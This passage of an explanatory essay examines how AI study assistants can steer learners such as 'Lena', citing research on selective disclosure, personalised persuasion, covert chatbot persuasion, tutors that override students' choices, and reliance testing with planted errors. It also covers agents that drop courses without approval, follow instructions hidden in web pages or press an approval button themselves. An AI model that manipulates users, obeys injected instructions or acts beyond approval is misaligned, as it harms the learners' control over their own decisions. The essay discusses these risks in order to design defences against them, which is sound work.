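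This method works only if Lena doesn't know what is missing. If she knew that the assistant always checked attendance and mentioned it only when it was poor, she could infer from its silence that hers was good. Publishing the rule would therefore make this omission ineffective, but the flags would still work.

### Order and personal framing

People also respond to the order of the evidence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products sold on Amazon. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage. The study tested how the same text works in different positions, but it did not test truthful summaries, because the researchers had edited the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative.

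On average, a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. Negative summaries had the larger effect, about 1.5 points when they came first. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. People also tended to underestimate the summaries, ranking the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases although it had moved their ratings more in about 28%. If this carries over to course planning, an assistant that opens with "30% fail" may influence Lena more than one that shows the same figure after comments from former students, and she may not notice.

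An AI's wording can matter even when its evidence stays the same. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three real companies, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. They chose companies that people could reasonably rank in any order, and the AI argued for a ranking assigned to it in advance. It linked its arguments to some participants' jobs, incomes, households and values, and matched its tone to other participants' personalities.

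Among people who received the personal arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of those who did not receive them. The arguments also moved rankings closer to the AI's. Matching the tone had no reliable effect. People who received personal arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more often right. Every version of the AI had instructions to remind people periodically that the decision was theirs, so telling Lena "it's your choice" may do little to protect her actual control over the decision.

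Using personal details isn't always manipulative. If Lena works evenings, her assistant should point out that tutoring would take five hours a week. The risk comes when the assistant has a preferred option and searches her personal details for reasons to support it, as the AI in this experiment did. The participants ranked anonymised companies and had no money at stake, so the effect on a real degree plan could be smaller.

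### How persuasive AI is in conversation

A conversational assistant can keep supplying reasons and answer each objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who argued for the same British policies in text chats. Elite debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, a conversation with an AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading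 models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. An assistant could therefore influence Lena with many true but one-sided facts, and she would have little chance of checking them all. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later,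 but Lena's registration closes long before then.

These participants had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use by building a general-purpose chatbot and giving it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

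| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When the chatbot raised it, it usually wrote just a few sentences. But rarity isn't the only reason, since people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

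This is good evidence against the idea that any chatbot can quietly change its users' minds about anything. It is less reassuring for Lena, because her assistant exists to discuss her courses and doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to her case. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced view or, without saying so, a more favourable one. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight-week covert campaign, but only half that of the open conversation.

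### Which defences work

Showing both sides equally would solve the problem of the missing attendance record if the assistant had to include the strongest fact on each side. It would not be enough to counter a persuasive conversation. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people could consult the arguments for and against each company throughout, but personal framing still changed their rankings. Equal space can also mislead by making a trivial reason look as important as a strong one.

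Another defence is to fix the disclosure rule before anyone sees a particular student's record. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention medical journals, which require researchers to register a trial before they enrol any patients. A university could commit its assistant to showing every student the same types of fact, so that the assistant could not leave out Lena's attendance because it was good. However, the rule that flagged 60% of students was also fixed in advance, so the content of the rule matters as much as the commitment to it. A better rule would require the assistant to show each student its most precise estimate of her risk. With perfect predictions, 30% of students would postpone.

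A second source could undo much of the steering. Flagged students are exactly at their 50% threshold, so a little good news would change their minds. If a flagged student learned a new fact that was half as common among those who fail as among those who pass, her risk would fall to 33%. The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this defence, because people who had already seen the AI summary still moved towards the reviews, especially when the two conflicted. But the source has to be independent, because an adviser who reads the same flag on his own screen adds no new evidence. Lena also has to consult the second source herself, whereas everyone in the experiment was shown the reviews.

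Stating what the system is optimised for, which seems the most obvious safeguard, may not stop it from steering the learner. The judge in the original example knows exactly what the prosecutor wants and still convicts more often. Other kinds of disclosure have limits too. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. Those labels concerned who wrote a message, not what the writer wanted. In Aghion and Tirole's model, knowing the adviser's aims helps the boss decide how much to investigate. If Lena learned that the university rewarded the assistant for lowering the failure rate, she would have a good reason to ask what it had left out, but she would still need some way of finding out.

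Audits could provide one. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. For a course assistant, an auditor would also need the student records. She could restore each omitted fact and see whether the estimated risk rose or fell. If the omissions nearly always made the risk look higher, she would have grounds to suspect steering, though the records might contain more reassuring facts than worrying ones. In the flagging example, she would have to compare the flags with the system's own predictions. Every flag would follow the published rule, but she would see that the system had predicted that half of the flagged students would pass and had not told them.

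### Selection and overload

Designers can reply that this asks too much, because any display that fits on a screen leaves something out. Showing everything could also make matters worse. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves more proposals that are bad for her. If Lena received forty facts about her record, she would probably rely on whatever summary appeared at the top, and whoever wrote it would gain real authority.

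This is a good argument against showing everything, but it doesn't justify choosing facts to produce a particular decision. The assistant could show its best estimate of Lena's risk and the few facts that change the estimate most, in either direction, with a link to the rest. She would then see the 39% estimate, her weak mark and her good attendance. This rule is short enough to use and doesn't depend on whether the university wants her to postpone.

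Choosing the evidence still involves a judgement about what matters. A display built around the risk of failing draws attention away from the drawbacks of a delay, so it should show the expected delay beside the risk, just as prominently. If the university has good reason to think that students underestimate how hard the course is, it can openly recommend postponing and give its reasons, so that Lena knows there is a view she can disagree with.

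## Letting learners edit, refuse and undo a proposed plan

Suppose Lena has read the evidence, is leaning towards waiting, and asks her assistant to draft a plan without statistics next term. Her registration won't change unless she accepts the draft. But she may not notice that the draft also moves other courses, or the software may carry out something slightly different from what she accepted.

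### From a draft to a changed plan

"Postpone statistics" is too vague to accept or refuse. In this example two later courses, epidemiology and survey methods, build on statistics and would have to wait for it, and next term would have a free slot. A proposal should spell out the change, the reason for it and its effects on the rest of the plan:

| Part of the proposal | What Lena sees |
|---|---|
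| Change | Statistics moves from next term to the same term next year |
| Reason | Estimated risk of failing now: 39%; no figures on students who waited |
| Side effects | Epidemiology and survey methods each move back a year; graduation may be later |
| Optional extra | Sociology fills the free slot next term |
| If she does nothing | She stays registered for statistics |
| Way back | The university holds her place in statistics for seven days |

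The row on doing nothing assumes she has already registered. If she hasn't, she could run out of time and end up with no place, and the assistant should warn her of that instead.

When Lena accepts, the assistant should check that the facts behind the proposal still hold. If sociology filled up overnight, the plan is no longer possible and she needs a new proposal. If the assistant gives up her place in statistics and then fails to get one in sociology, she is left with neither, so the registration system should make both changes together or make neither.

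The assistant should then save the old plan, the new plan, the evidence Lena saw and the changes she accepted. If the university later corrects her mark in the prerequisite course, she can use this record to find which decisions depended on the wrong mark.

Undoing a change gets harder with time. The next day, Lena can return to the old plan. Two weeks later, she may have taken a job during the hours of the statistics course, so returning to it would create a clash. A late reversal is in effect a new proposal with its own side effects. The seven-day hold also helps her more than an undo button, which cannot give her back a place that another student has taken.

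### Why accept and reject are not enough

Many AI tools let people respond to a suggestion in only two ways. In *Mixed-Initiative Context*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explored what other options people want, using Contextify, a chat program that displays a conversation as a map. Users can open side branches, edit earlier messages, or exclude messages so the AI no longer uses them. The AI can suggest changes, such as a new branch when the subject shifts, but they take effect only if the user approves.

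Six people used ChatGPT for one 15-minute design task and Contextify for another. One of them preferred to put a suggestion in a separate branch and "leave it for now". Another feared that a very active AI would reduce him to clicking accept and leave him with an "empty head". A third wanted any change to the AI's output to leave a visible trace. With only six participants and sessions of about an hour, the study can't show how common these views are, but the comments point to responses that accept and reject buttons don't allow.

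With partial acceptance, Lena could postpone statistics but leave the free slot empty. However, some changes depend on others. Her proposal contains three: moving statistics, moving the two later courses, and adding sociology. Only four of the eight possible combinations work, because she can't move statistics and leave epidemiology where it is, or add sociology while statistics still fills the slot. The assistant should therefore tie dependent changes together and let her choose freely among the rest.

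A learner can respond to a proposed plan with a counter-proposal. For example, she might ask to keep statistics and drop an elective instead, which would free five hours a week for tutoring. The assistant then works out the side effects of her version and returns it for her approval. Making a counter-proposal gives her practice at planning that she wouldn't get from clicking "accept".

A "decide later" button gives Lena time, for instance to see her adviser on Thursday. Borchers and colleagues point out that tutoring systems often leave out options beyond the screen, such as asking a teacher or taking a break, and the button makes room for these. The assistant should show the deadline next to the button and must never treat silence as consent. It should also be cautious about inferring preferences from silence. Contextify infers a user's preferences from ignored suggestions as well as accepted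 and rejected ones, but Lena may ignore a proposal only because she has an essay due.

Sometimes a proposed plan rests on a false assumption. If the assistant wrongly assumes that Lena works every evening, she should be able to correct that once and see every suggestion based on it change. Contextify's exclude function does something similar for conversations, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that users still can't see which of the remaining messages the model uses.

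All these responses take effort. For moving a study session by an hour, two buttons and an undo are enough.

### Three study planners

Researchers have built several planners that let learners revise what the AI drafts. They differ in how the learner makes a change and when it takes effect.

| System | How the plan changes | What the learner controls |
|---|---|---|
| PlanGlow | The learner edits her goals, level or available time, replaces a video, or asks in a chat | She starts each change, and the AI rewrites the plan to fit |
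| LearnMate² | The learner asks for an adjusted plan after a quiz, and the AI proposes changes | She accepts, modifies or rejects them |
| Agentic University | AI agents propose changes to her learning path based on her work and feedback | A change to the path needs her confirmation |

In *PlanGlow*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 24 students make study plans with their own system, with a simpler one based on GPT-4o, and with Khanmigo, in sessions of 1 to 1.5 hours. Twenty ranked PlanGlow first, some in a tie. The students rated it higher for explaining its choices and for producing the plan they wanted. But they felt no more able to revise a plan with it than with the other two systems, and only two students used its in-line editing.

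Students did, however, swap videos. On average they opened the list of alternatives about six times and swapped in 3.5 videos. One student was glad to include a YouTuber she already liked. Learners may find it easier to pick a replacement than to rewrite a setting and wait for a new plan. If so, Lena's assistant should place two or three workable alternatives next to each proposed change. The study measured students' opinions and the quality of the plans, but not whether anyone followed a plan or learned from it.

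Wang, Lee and Mutlu (2026) added the accept, modify or reject step in *LearnMate²* after an earlier trial in which five participants wanted to adjust a plan as their circumstances changed, but disliked prompting the AI for a whole new plan each time. In the main study, 16 adults used both LearnMate² and Khan Academy with Gemini, Google's AI model, in a single session of about 1.5 hours. They scored 13.4 out of 15 on one history quiz with LearnMate² and 10.9 with Khan Academy and Gemini. On another quiz, scored out of 10, they got 7.9 and 5.9 respectively.

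Those gains don't show whether approving changes helps, because participants took the quizzes before revising their plans. The interviews are more relevant, and in them five of the 16 participants preferred shared planning to full automation, partly because they doubted that the AI would understand their needs. One of the five liked to treat the AI's plan as a "rough outline" and adjust it, because they would be the one taking the exam, but said it was easier to let the system adjust the plan when they felt lazy. Another participant praised LearnMate² for "doing the thinking for me". Learners may therefore want the right to edit a plan but seldom use it.

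*Agentic University* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the third system, which assigns planning, mentoring, assessment and replanning to different AI agents. The learner and the agents maintain a shared programme of goals, activities and tests. The programme's history links each confirmed change to the evidence behind it, which is close to the record Lena needs. An earlier system, GenMentor, also asked for the learner's approval before changing a path.

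People who used Agentic University gained an average of 12.19 points on a 50-point assessment, compared with 5.61 in the comparison group. The system also includes its own lessons and tests, so the result does not show how much the confirmation step contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups the same planner and have only one group confirm changes to their plans.

### Challenging the system's estimate

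Lena may accept the logic of a proposal but dispute the estimate behind it. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that she has mastered the algebra needed for statistics at 40%, and she thinks that is too low. An open learner model shows her the estimate. Some versions also let her challenge it, and they differ in who has the last word:

| Version | What Lena can do | Who has the last word on the estimate |
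|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | Read it | The system |
| Editable | Replace it with her own | Lena |
| Persuadable | Ask for a chance to prove it wrong | The system, after new evidence |
| Negotiated | Exchange reasons with the system and look for agreement | Neither alone; without agreement, both views can stay on record |

In a persuadable model, she might answer some algebra questions. Assume that a student who has mastered the material answers correctly 90% of the time and one who hasn't guesses correctly 20% of the time. After one correct answer, the estimate rises to:

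(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

A second correct answer raises it to 93%. A wrong first answer would have lowered it to about 8%, so the challenge is risky for her. In a negotiated model, she could also explain that she was ill during the algebra test, and the system could offer a compromise or ask for more evidence.

A fair system should let learners challenge estimates that are too low or too high. Before building Agentic University, its developers interviewed seven people about how they learn, work or teach. AI tools had discounted one doctoral student's earlier scientific training because the student was labelled as being in the humanities. Another learner said that a project that ran "does not say much", because AI had helped to repair it, so an estimate based on that project could be too high.

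The evidence on open learner models is mostly about letting learners choose tasks, rather than letting them change the system's estimates of what they know. Borchers and colleagues' paper on algebra practice cites studies in which learners who could select tasks through an interactive model learned more or trusted the system more. In Xie and colleagues' Python experiment, adding mastery estimates and recommendations to free choice did not clearly raise test scores. These results do not show whether learners benefit from disputing an estimate, or whether persuading the system to change it works better than editing it directly.

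The choice of version can therefore depend on who knows more about the matter. Lena should be able to edit facts about her own life, such as her working hours or an illness. For a skill such as algebra, persuasion seems safer, because an overconfident student could otherwise remove a useful warning. Even if Lena fails to persuade the assistant and it still shows 40%, she can register for statistics.

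### Tutors that override a student's choice

Some tutoring programs ask students to choose but can override the choice. *Student-Tutor Mixed-Initiative Decision-making Supported by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Ju, Yang and colleagues presented at a 2022 conference on AI in education, describes one such program, Pyrenees, which teaches probability to computer science students. For each problem, a student chooses to study a worked example, solve the problem alone, or solve it with the tutor. Pyrenees overrides the choice only if the decision is "critical" and the student has not picked the option it predicts to be best.

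To identify critical decisions, the software learned from the records of 1,307 earlier students how much each option tends to add to the final learning gain. If it predicts a gain of 0.30 from the best option and 0.28 from the worst, the choice hardly matters, so the student's choice stands. If the predictions are 0.35 and 0.10, the tutor may step in. A decision counts as critical if the gap between the best and worst options exceeds the median gap in the training data, or if the software predicts an unusually good or bad immediate effect. About half of all decisions, or more, therefore count as critical.

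Ju and colleagues compared 58 students who used this design with 47 whose tutor made every decision by an instructor's rule. The average learning gain, adjusted for how much room each student had to improve, was 0.13 with the shared design and −0.06 with the instructor's rule, a statistically significant difference. Gains could be negative because the final test added harder problems. Final scores (81% and 78%) did not differ significantly.

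When the tutor overrode a student, it gave a reason, such as "Try to solve this one yourself." But it picked the message at random from a set written for that type of change, so the student had no real argument to assess. It also overrode stronger students more often than weaker ones, an average of 4.9 times compared with 3.5, which shows that a system can interfere most with the people best able to choose. Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to the software's goal of raising students' gains, since students who already score well have little room to gain.

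In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) compared two ways of training a tutor to override students' choices, again using Pyrenees. One policy learned from the records of 2,716 students which options led to the largest gains. The other imitated 244 students who had chosen freely, giving more weight to those who learned most. Unlike Ju's tutor, both policies overrode every choice that differed from their own. In a third group, the software assigned the options at random. Under each policy, 39 students made ten choices each, 390 in all.

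| | Policy trained to maximise gains | Policy trained to imitate students | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices overridden | 66.7% | 28.2% | No choice offered |
| Problems solved alone | 23% | 82% | 32% |
| Worked examples | 77% | 16% | 35% |
| Problems solved jointly | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| Average final test score | 84.2% | 90.8% | 84.6% |
| Average hours with the tutor | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.44 |

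Students under the policy that overrode less had better test scores. After adjustment for scores on the first test, the difference was just significant (p = 0.048) on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The two policies did not differ significantly on the other four measures of learning. These comparisons include only 26 or 27 students per group, because Islam excluded those who already had perfect scores. The random group also includes 11 students from the previous year.

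Even if the advantage is real, fewer overrides may not be the cause. One policy mostly made students solve problems alone, and the other mostly showed them worked examples. Students under the first policy also spent longer with the tutor. Either difference could explain the scores.

The low override rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because students mostly chose what the imitating policy would have chosen. Islam's counts imply that this policy overrode only 9 of the 240 choices to solve a problem alone, but 62 of the 65 choices to solve one jointly. Students in the two groups began with similar preferences, but those under the imitating policy later asked for joint problems about half as often as those under the other policy, perhaps because they had learned that such requests would be overridden. An evaluator should therefore count how often a system lets a student's choice stand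 when its policy would have chosen differently, which never happened under either of these policies.

The case for overriding learners' choices is still reasonable. Ju and colleagues cite research in which students waited too long before asking for hints and even college students picked unsuitable problems. Islam cites earlier studies on Pyrenees in which choice with overrides led to better results than choice alone. A wrong override wastes a few minutes, and researchers can soon tell from test scores whether the policy works. Students who choose poorly may also benefit from being steered towards better practice before they have learned to find it themselves.

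Sanz Ausin and Chi, however, found no significant difference in learning between students who made their own decisions and students who followed an expert's policy, though a learned policy with explanations did beat the expert's. To justify overriding students' decisions, a policy must therefore do better than their own choices would, even if an expert designed it. Ju's and Islam's experiments can't show this because neither included a group with free choice. They also measured students' performance in probability, not whether students became better at choosing how to study.

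Under the stricter policy, the tutor overrode all ten choices for twelve of the 39 students. Calling that "student choice" is misleading. A tutor that can override choices should ask students for a preference and warn them that it may assign something else. The case for overriding is much weaker for Lena's courses, because a mistake lasts far longer and no test score would soon reveal it.

### Making approval binding

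A confirmation button protects Lena only if the software cannot act without it. This was a minor worry when most study planners could change only their own calendars, but AI companies now offer personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Suppose Lena connects such an agent to her university account. The agent has instructions to ask before it changes a course, and an "accept" button appears on her screen. But if the account's login allows the agent to drop courses, only those instructions prevent it from dropping one without her approval. She could lose her place in statistics if the agent misread a complaint about the course as a request to drop it, or followed an instruction that someone had hidden in a web page. The button would not stop the agent, because the registration system does not check whether she pressed it.

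The university can close this gap by checking approval where the change happens:

1. The agent gets its own login, which lets it read the catalogue and Lena's plan and write drafts, but not change her registration.
2. When it has a proposal, it sends the exact changes to the registration system.
3. The registration system shows those changes to Lena and asks her to approve them, for instance with a passcode on her phone.
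4. Her approval covers those changes only, works once, and expires after a short time.
5. The registration system makes the changes, and refuses anything that differs from what she approved.

The third step has to happen where the agent cannot reach. An agent that controls Lena's browser could press the accept button itself, and the record would show that she had agreed.

Permissions also have to cover indirect ways of taking a blocked action. An agent that cannot drop a course might still email the department in Lena's name and ask to withdraw her. The university should not accept a withdrawal by email alone, and Lena should let the agent draft messages to the university but send them herself. An undo button would not be enough for emails or purchases, because she can't recall an email that someone has read, and a refund depends on the seller.

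If the agent asked Lena to approve everything, though, she would soon approve without reading. She could let it move study sessions in her own calendar, with a log and an undo button, and spend up to a small limit on books. It would still need separate approval for registration, withdrawal and messages in her name. She should be able to revoke any of these permissions immediately, and the agent should be unable to extend them.

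## Testing whether learners really decide

A registration system that checks for Lena's approval can ensure that nobody changes her courses without it, but she may approve whatever her assistant proposes without deciding for herself. To find out whether students really decide, an evaluator has to see what they do when the assistant is wrong and what they can do without it.

### A test in four steps

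Suppose the university tests the assistant on practice cases, each about an invented student with two possible plans. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* recommends a similar approach in medicine, where invented patients let hospitals test how doctors use an AI before it affects anyone's care. Experienced advisers agree beforehand which plan is right in each case. The test then has four steps:

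1. The student reads the case and records her choice, her confidence and her main reason.
2. The assistant proposes a plan. Most proposals are right, but the evaluator has planted a mistake in some, such as a missed prerequisite.
3. The software logs whether she accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, which evidence she opens and how long she takes.
4. Some weeks later, she plans new cases of similar difficulty without the assistant.

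A comparison group does all the cases without AI.

With a record of her first choice, the evaluator can separate mistakes the assistant caused from mistakes she would have made anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers can then compare the final decisions with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two. But choosing first can make people less open to advice, as it did with Fogliato's veterinary radiologists. The evaluator could therefore ask for a first choice in a random half of the cases and check whether students treat the assistant's proposals differently in the other half.

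Researchers need to plant errors because a good assistant may make too few mistakes to study. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested learners with a chatbot that made factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the details. The 177 participants were learning introductory statistics. They could use an online textbook and search the web, and they were offered a small bonus for using a button to report problems. They still had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their accuracy on practice problems was 25–30% when they encountered errors, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that most were misled.

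Experts also miss planted errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which built its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A test with planted errors only at the start would miss this build-up of trust.

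### Consent and debriefing

An evaluator who plants errors is deliberately giving students false information, so an ethics committee should approve the test first. Before students consent, the evaluator should tell them that some proposals will be wrong, but not which ones. Students should be able to withdraw without affecting their grades, and their teachers should not see individual results.

The warning may make students more careful than usual, which would cause the test to underestimate over-reliance. That seems acceptable, since participants in the statistics experiment missed most errors even with a bonus for reporting them. An evaluator who conceals more, for instance by presenting a scripted assistant as a real product, needs a stronger justification for the test and must reveal the deception in the debriefing.

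The evaluator should debrief students before they leave. The evaluator identifies every planted error, explains the right answer and asks students to redo one affected case to check that they have understood the correction. Students should also get the corrections in writing, because someone who half-remembers a false prerequisite could act on it when she registers.

### Reliance formulas and a worked example

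The log gives the evaluator six basic measures:

Acceptance rate = proposals accepted / all proposals

Override rate (the learner overrides the assistant) = proposals rejected / all proposals

Over-reliance rate = wrong proposals accepted / all wrong proposals

Under-reliance rate = right proposals rejected / all right proposals

Accuracy = correct final decisions / all decisions

Switching rate = choices changed to match the assistant / choices that at first differed from it

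Suppose two groups use different versions of the assistant, and each group responds to 200 proposals, 150 right and 50 wrong. Each case has two options, so rejecting a wrong proposal means choosing the right plan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 120 of 150 (80%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Wrong proposals accepted (over-reliance) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Right proposals rejected (under-reliance) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
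| Acceptance rate | 75% | 90% |
| Override rate | 25% | 10% |
| Accuracy | (120 + 20) / 200 = 70% | (135 + 5) / 200 = 70% |

Both groups have the same accuracy, but only group A accepts right proposals more often than wrong ones, by 20 percentage points. If it had accepted 75% of the proposals at random, its accuracy would have fallen to 62.5%. Group B's higher acceptance rate is not a sign of success, because it accepts 90% of the proposals whether they are right or wrong and would have done just as well by rejecting one in ten at random.

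Group A's judgement is still not good enough, because accepting every proposal would have given 75%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains why we can learn so little from an acceptance rate alone. People who accept every proposal match the AI's accuracy, but people who reject some can do much better or worse, depending on which ones they reject. Here, a group that accepted 75% of proposals could score anywhere from 50% to 100%.

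The tie also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right only half the time and the groups still accepted right and wrong proposals at the same rates, group A would score 60% and group B 50%. If it were right 90% of the time, group A would score 76% and group B 82%. A university that looked only at the groups' current scores would not know which version would lead to higher scores if an update made the assistant worse.

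Even 50 wrong proposals leave a lot of uncertainty. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for group A's 20-point difference would run from about 5 to 35 points. It would be wider if a few students made most of the decisions.

### What the first choice adds

Suppose that both groups' first choices were right in 120 of the 200 cases and that students never changed a choice the assistant agreed with.

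| First choice | Proposal | Cases | Accepted by A | Accepted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The student's first choice differed from the AI's proposal in 90 cases. Group A switched in 40 of them (44%) and group B in 70 (78%). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that the other 110 cases can't be used to measure reliance, because the student and the AI already agreed.

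*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures to separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first choices that people correct when the AI is right, which is 50% for group A and 75% for group B. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first choices that people keep when the AI is wrong, which is 67% for group A and 17% for group B. After seeing the AI's advice, group A corrected 30 mistakes and abandoned 10 right choices, while group B corrected 45 and abandoned 25. Both groups gained 20 correct decisions overall, even though group B gave up far more right choices.

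Studies define over-reliance differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Group A accepted 60% of wrong proposals but abandoned only 33% of the right first choices that a wrong proposal contradicted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists a formula that divides the number of these abandoned choices by the number of all initial disagreements, which would give 11%.

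Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments. Thirteen measured over-reliance, ten measured relative AI reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance. They concluded that researchers haven't settled on a common set of measures. Twenty experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Very few experiments looked at how reliance changes over time or whether people lose skills.

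Under-reliance matters because it can be common too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT during quizzes. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 conversations (14.6%), and followed an incorrect one in 13 (4.1%). The study concludes that they did not over-rely on the AI, but they may often have done so when it was wrong, since they rejected incorrect advice and answered correctly in only nine conversations. The formula divides by the number of wrong proposals because students can follow wrong advice only when they receive it.

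### More agreement without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern much like group B's. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

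| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose as people saw more, mostly because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right, though no group matched the AI's 75%. A designer could mistake this gain for better judgment of the advice, but the difference between the two acceptance rates barely changed, from about 12 points with the overall verdict alone to 13 with everything added.

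Showing people the separate verdicts made a difference only when the verdicts agreed. On those cars, people rejected 25% of the wrong advice when they saw the verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they didn't. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, but people seem to have taken it as confirmation. Lena's assistant could mislead her in the same way if it presented "your marks" and "your attendance" as two agreeing sources when one model had interpreted both.

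The experiment is a limited test of who decides. Participants saw the advice along with the car, so the researchers could not tell which judgements the advice had changed. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not find out when the AI was reliable.

### What learners can do when the AI is gone

A student who judges proposals well may still be unable to plan without them. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. One group worked on problems with an AI that supplied answers on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided.

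| Task | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment shows how to run such a test fairly. The original experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass that check by using the AI, so the second used a test before the AI appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and then removed it, so that both groups lost some help. The effect on correct answers became smaller but remained significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than those who had asked for hints. However,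 participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain this.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such harm. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve with or without AI, then had everyone answer questions about it without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. Among AI users, heavy use was associated with much better unaided answers only when people had also put sustained effort into the task. The questions were about the problem people had just worked on, and good answers could earn them money. Liu and colleagues used new problems and paid people the same whatever they answered. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

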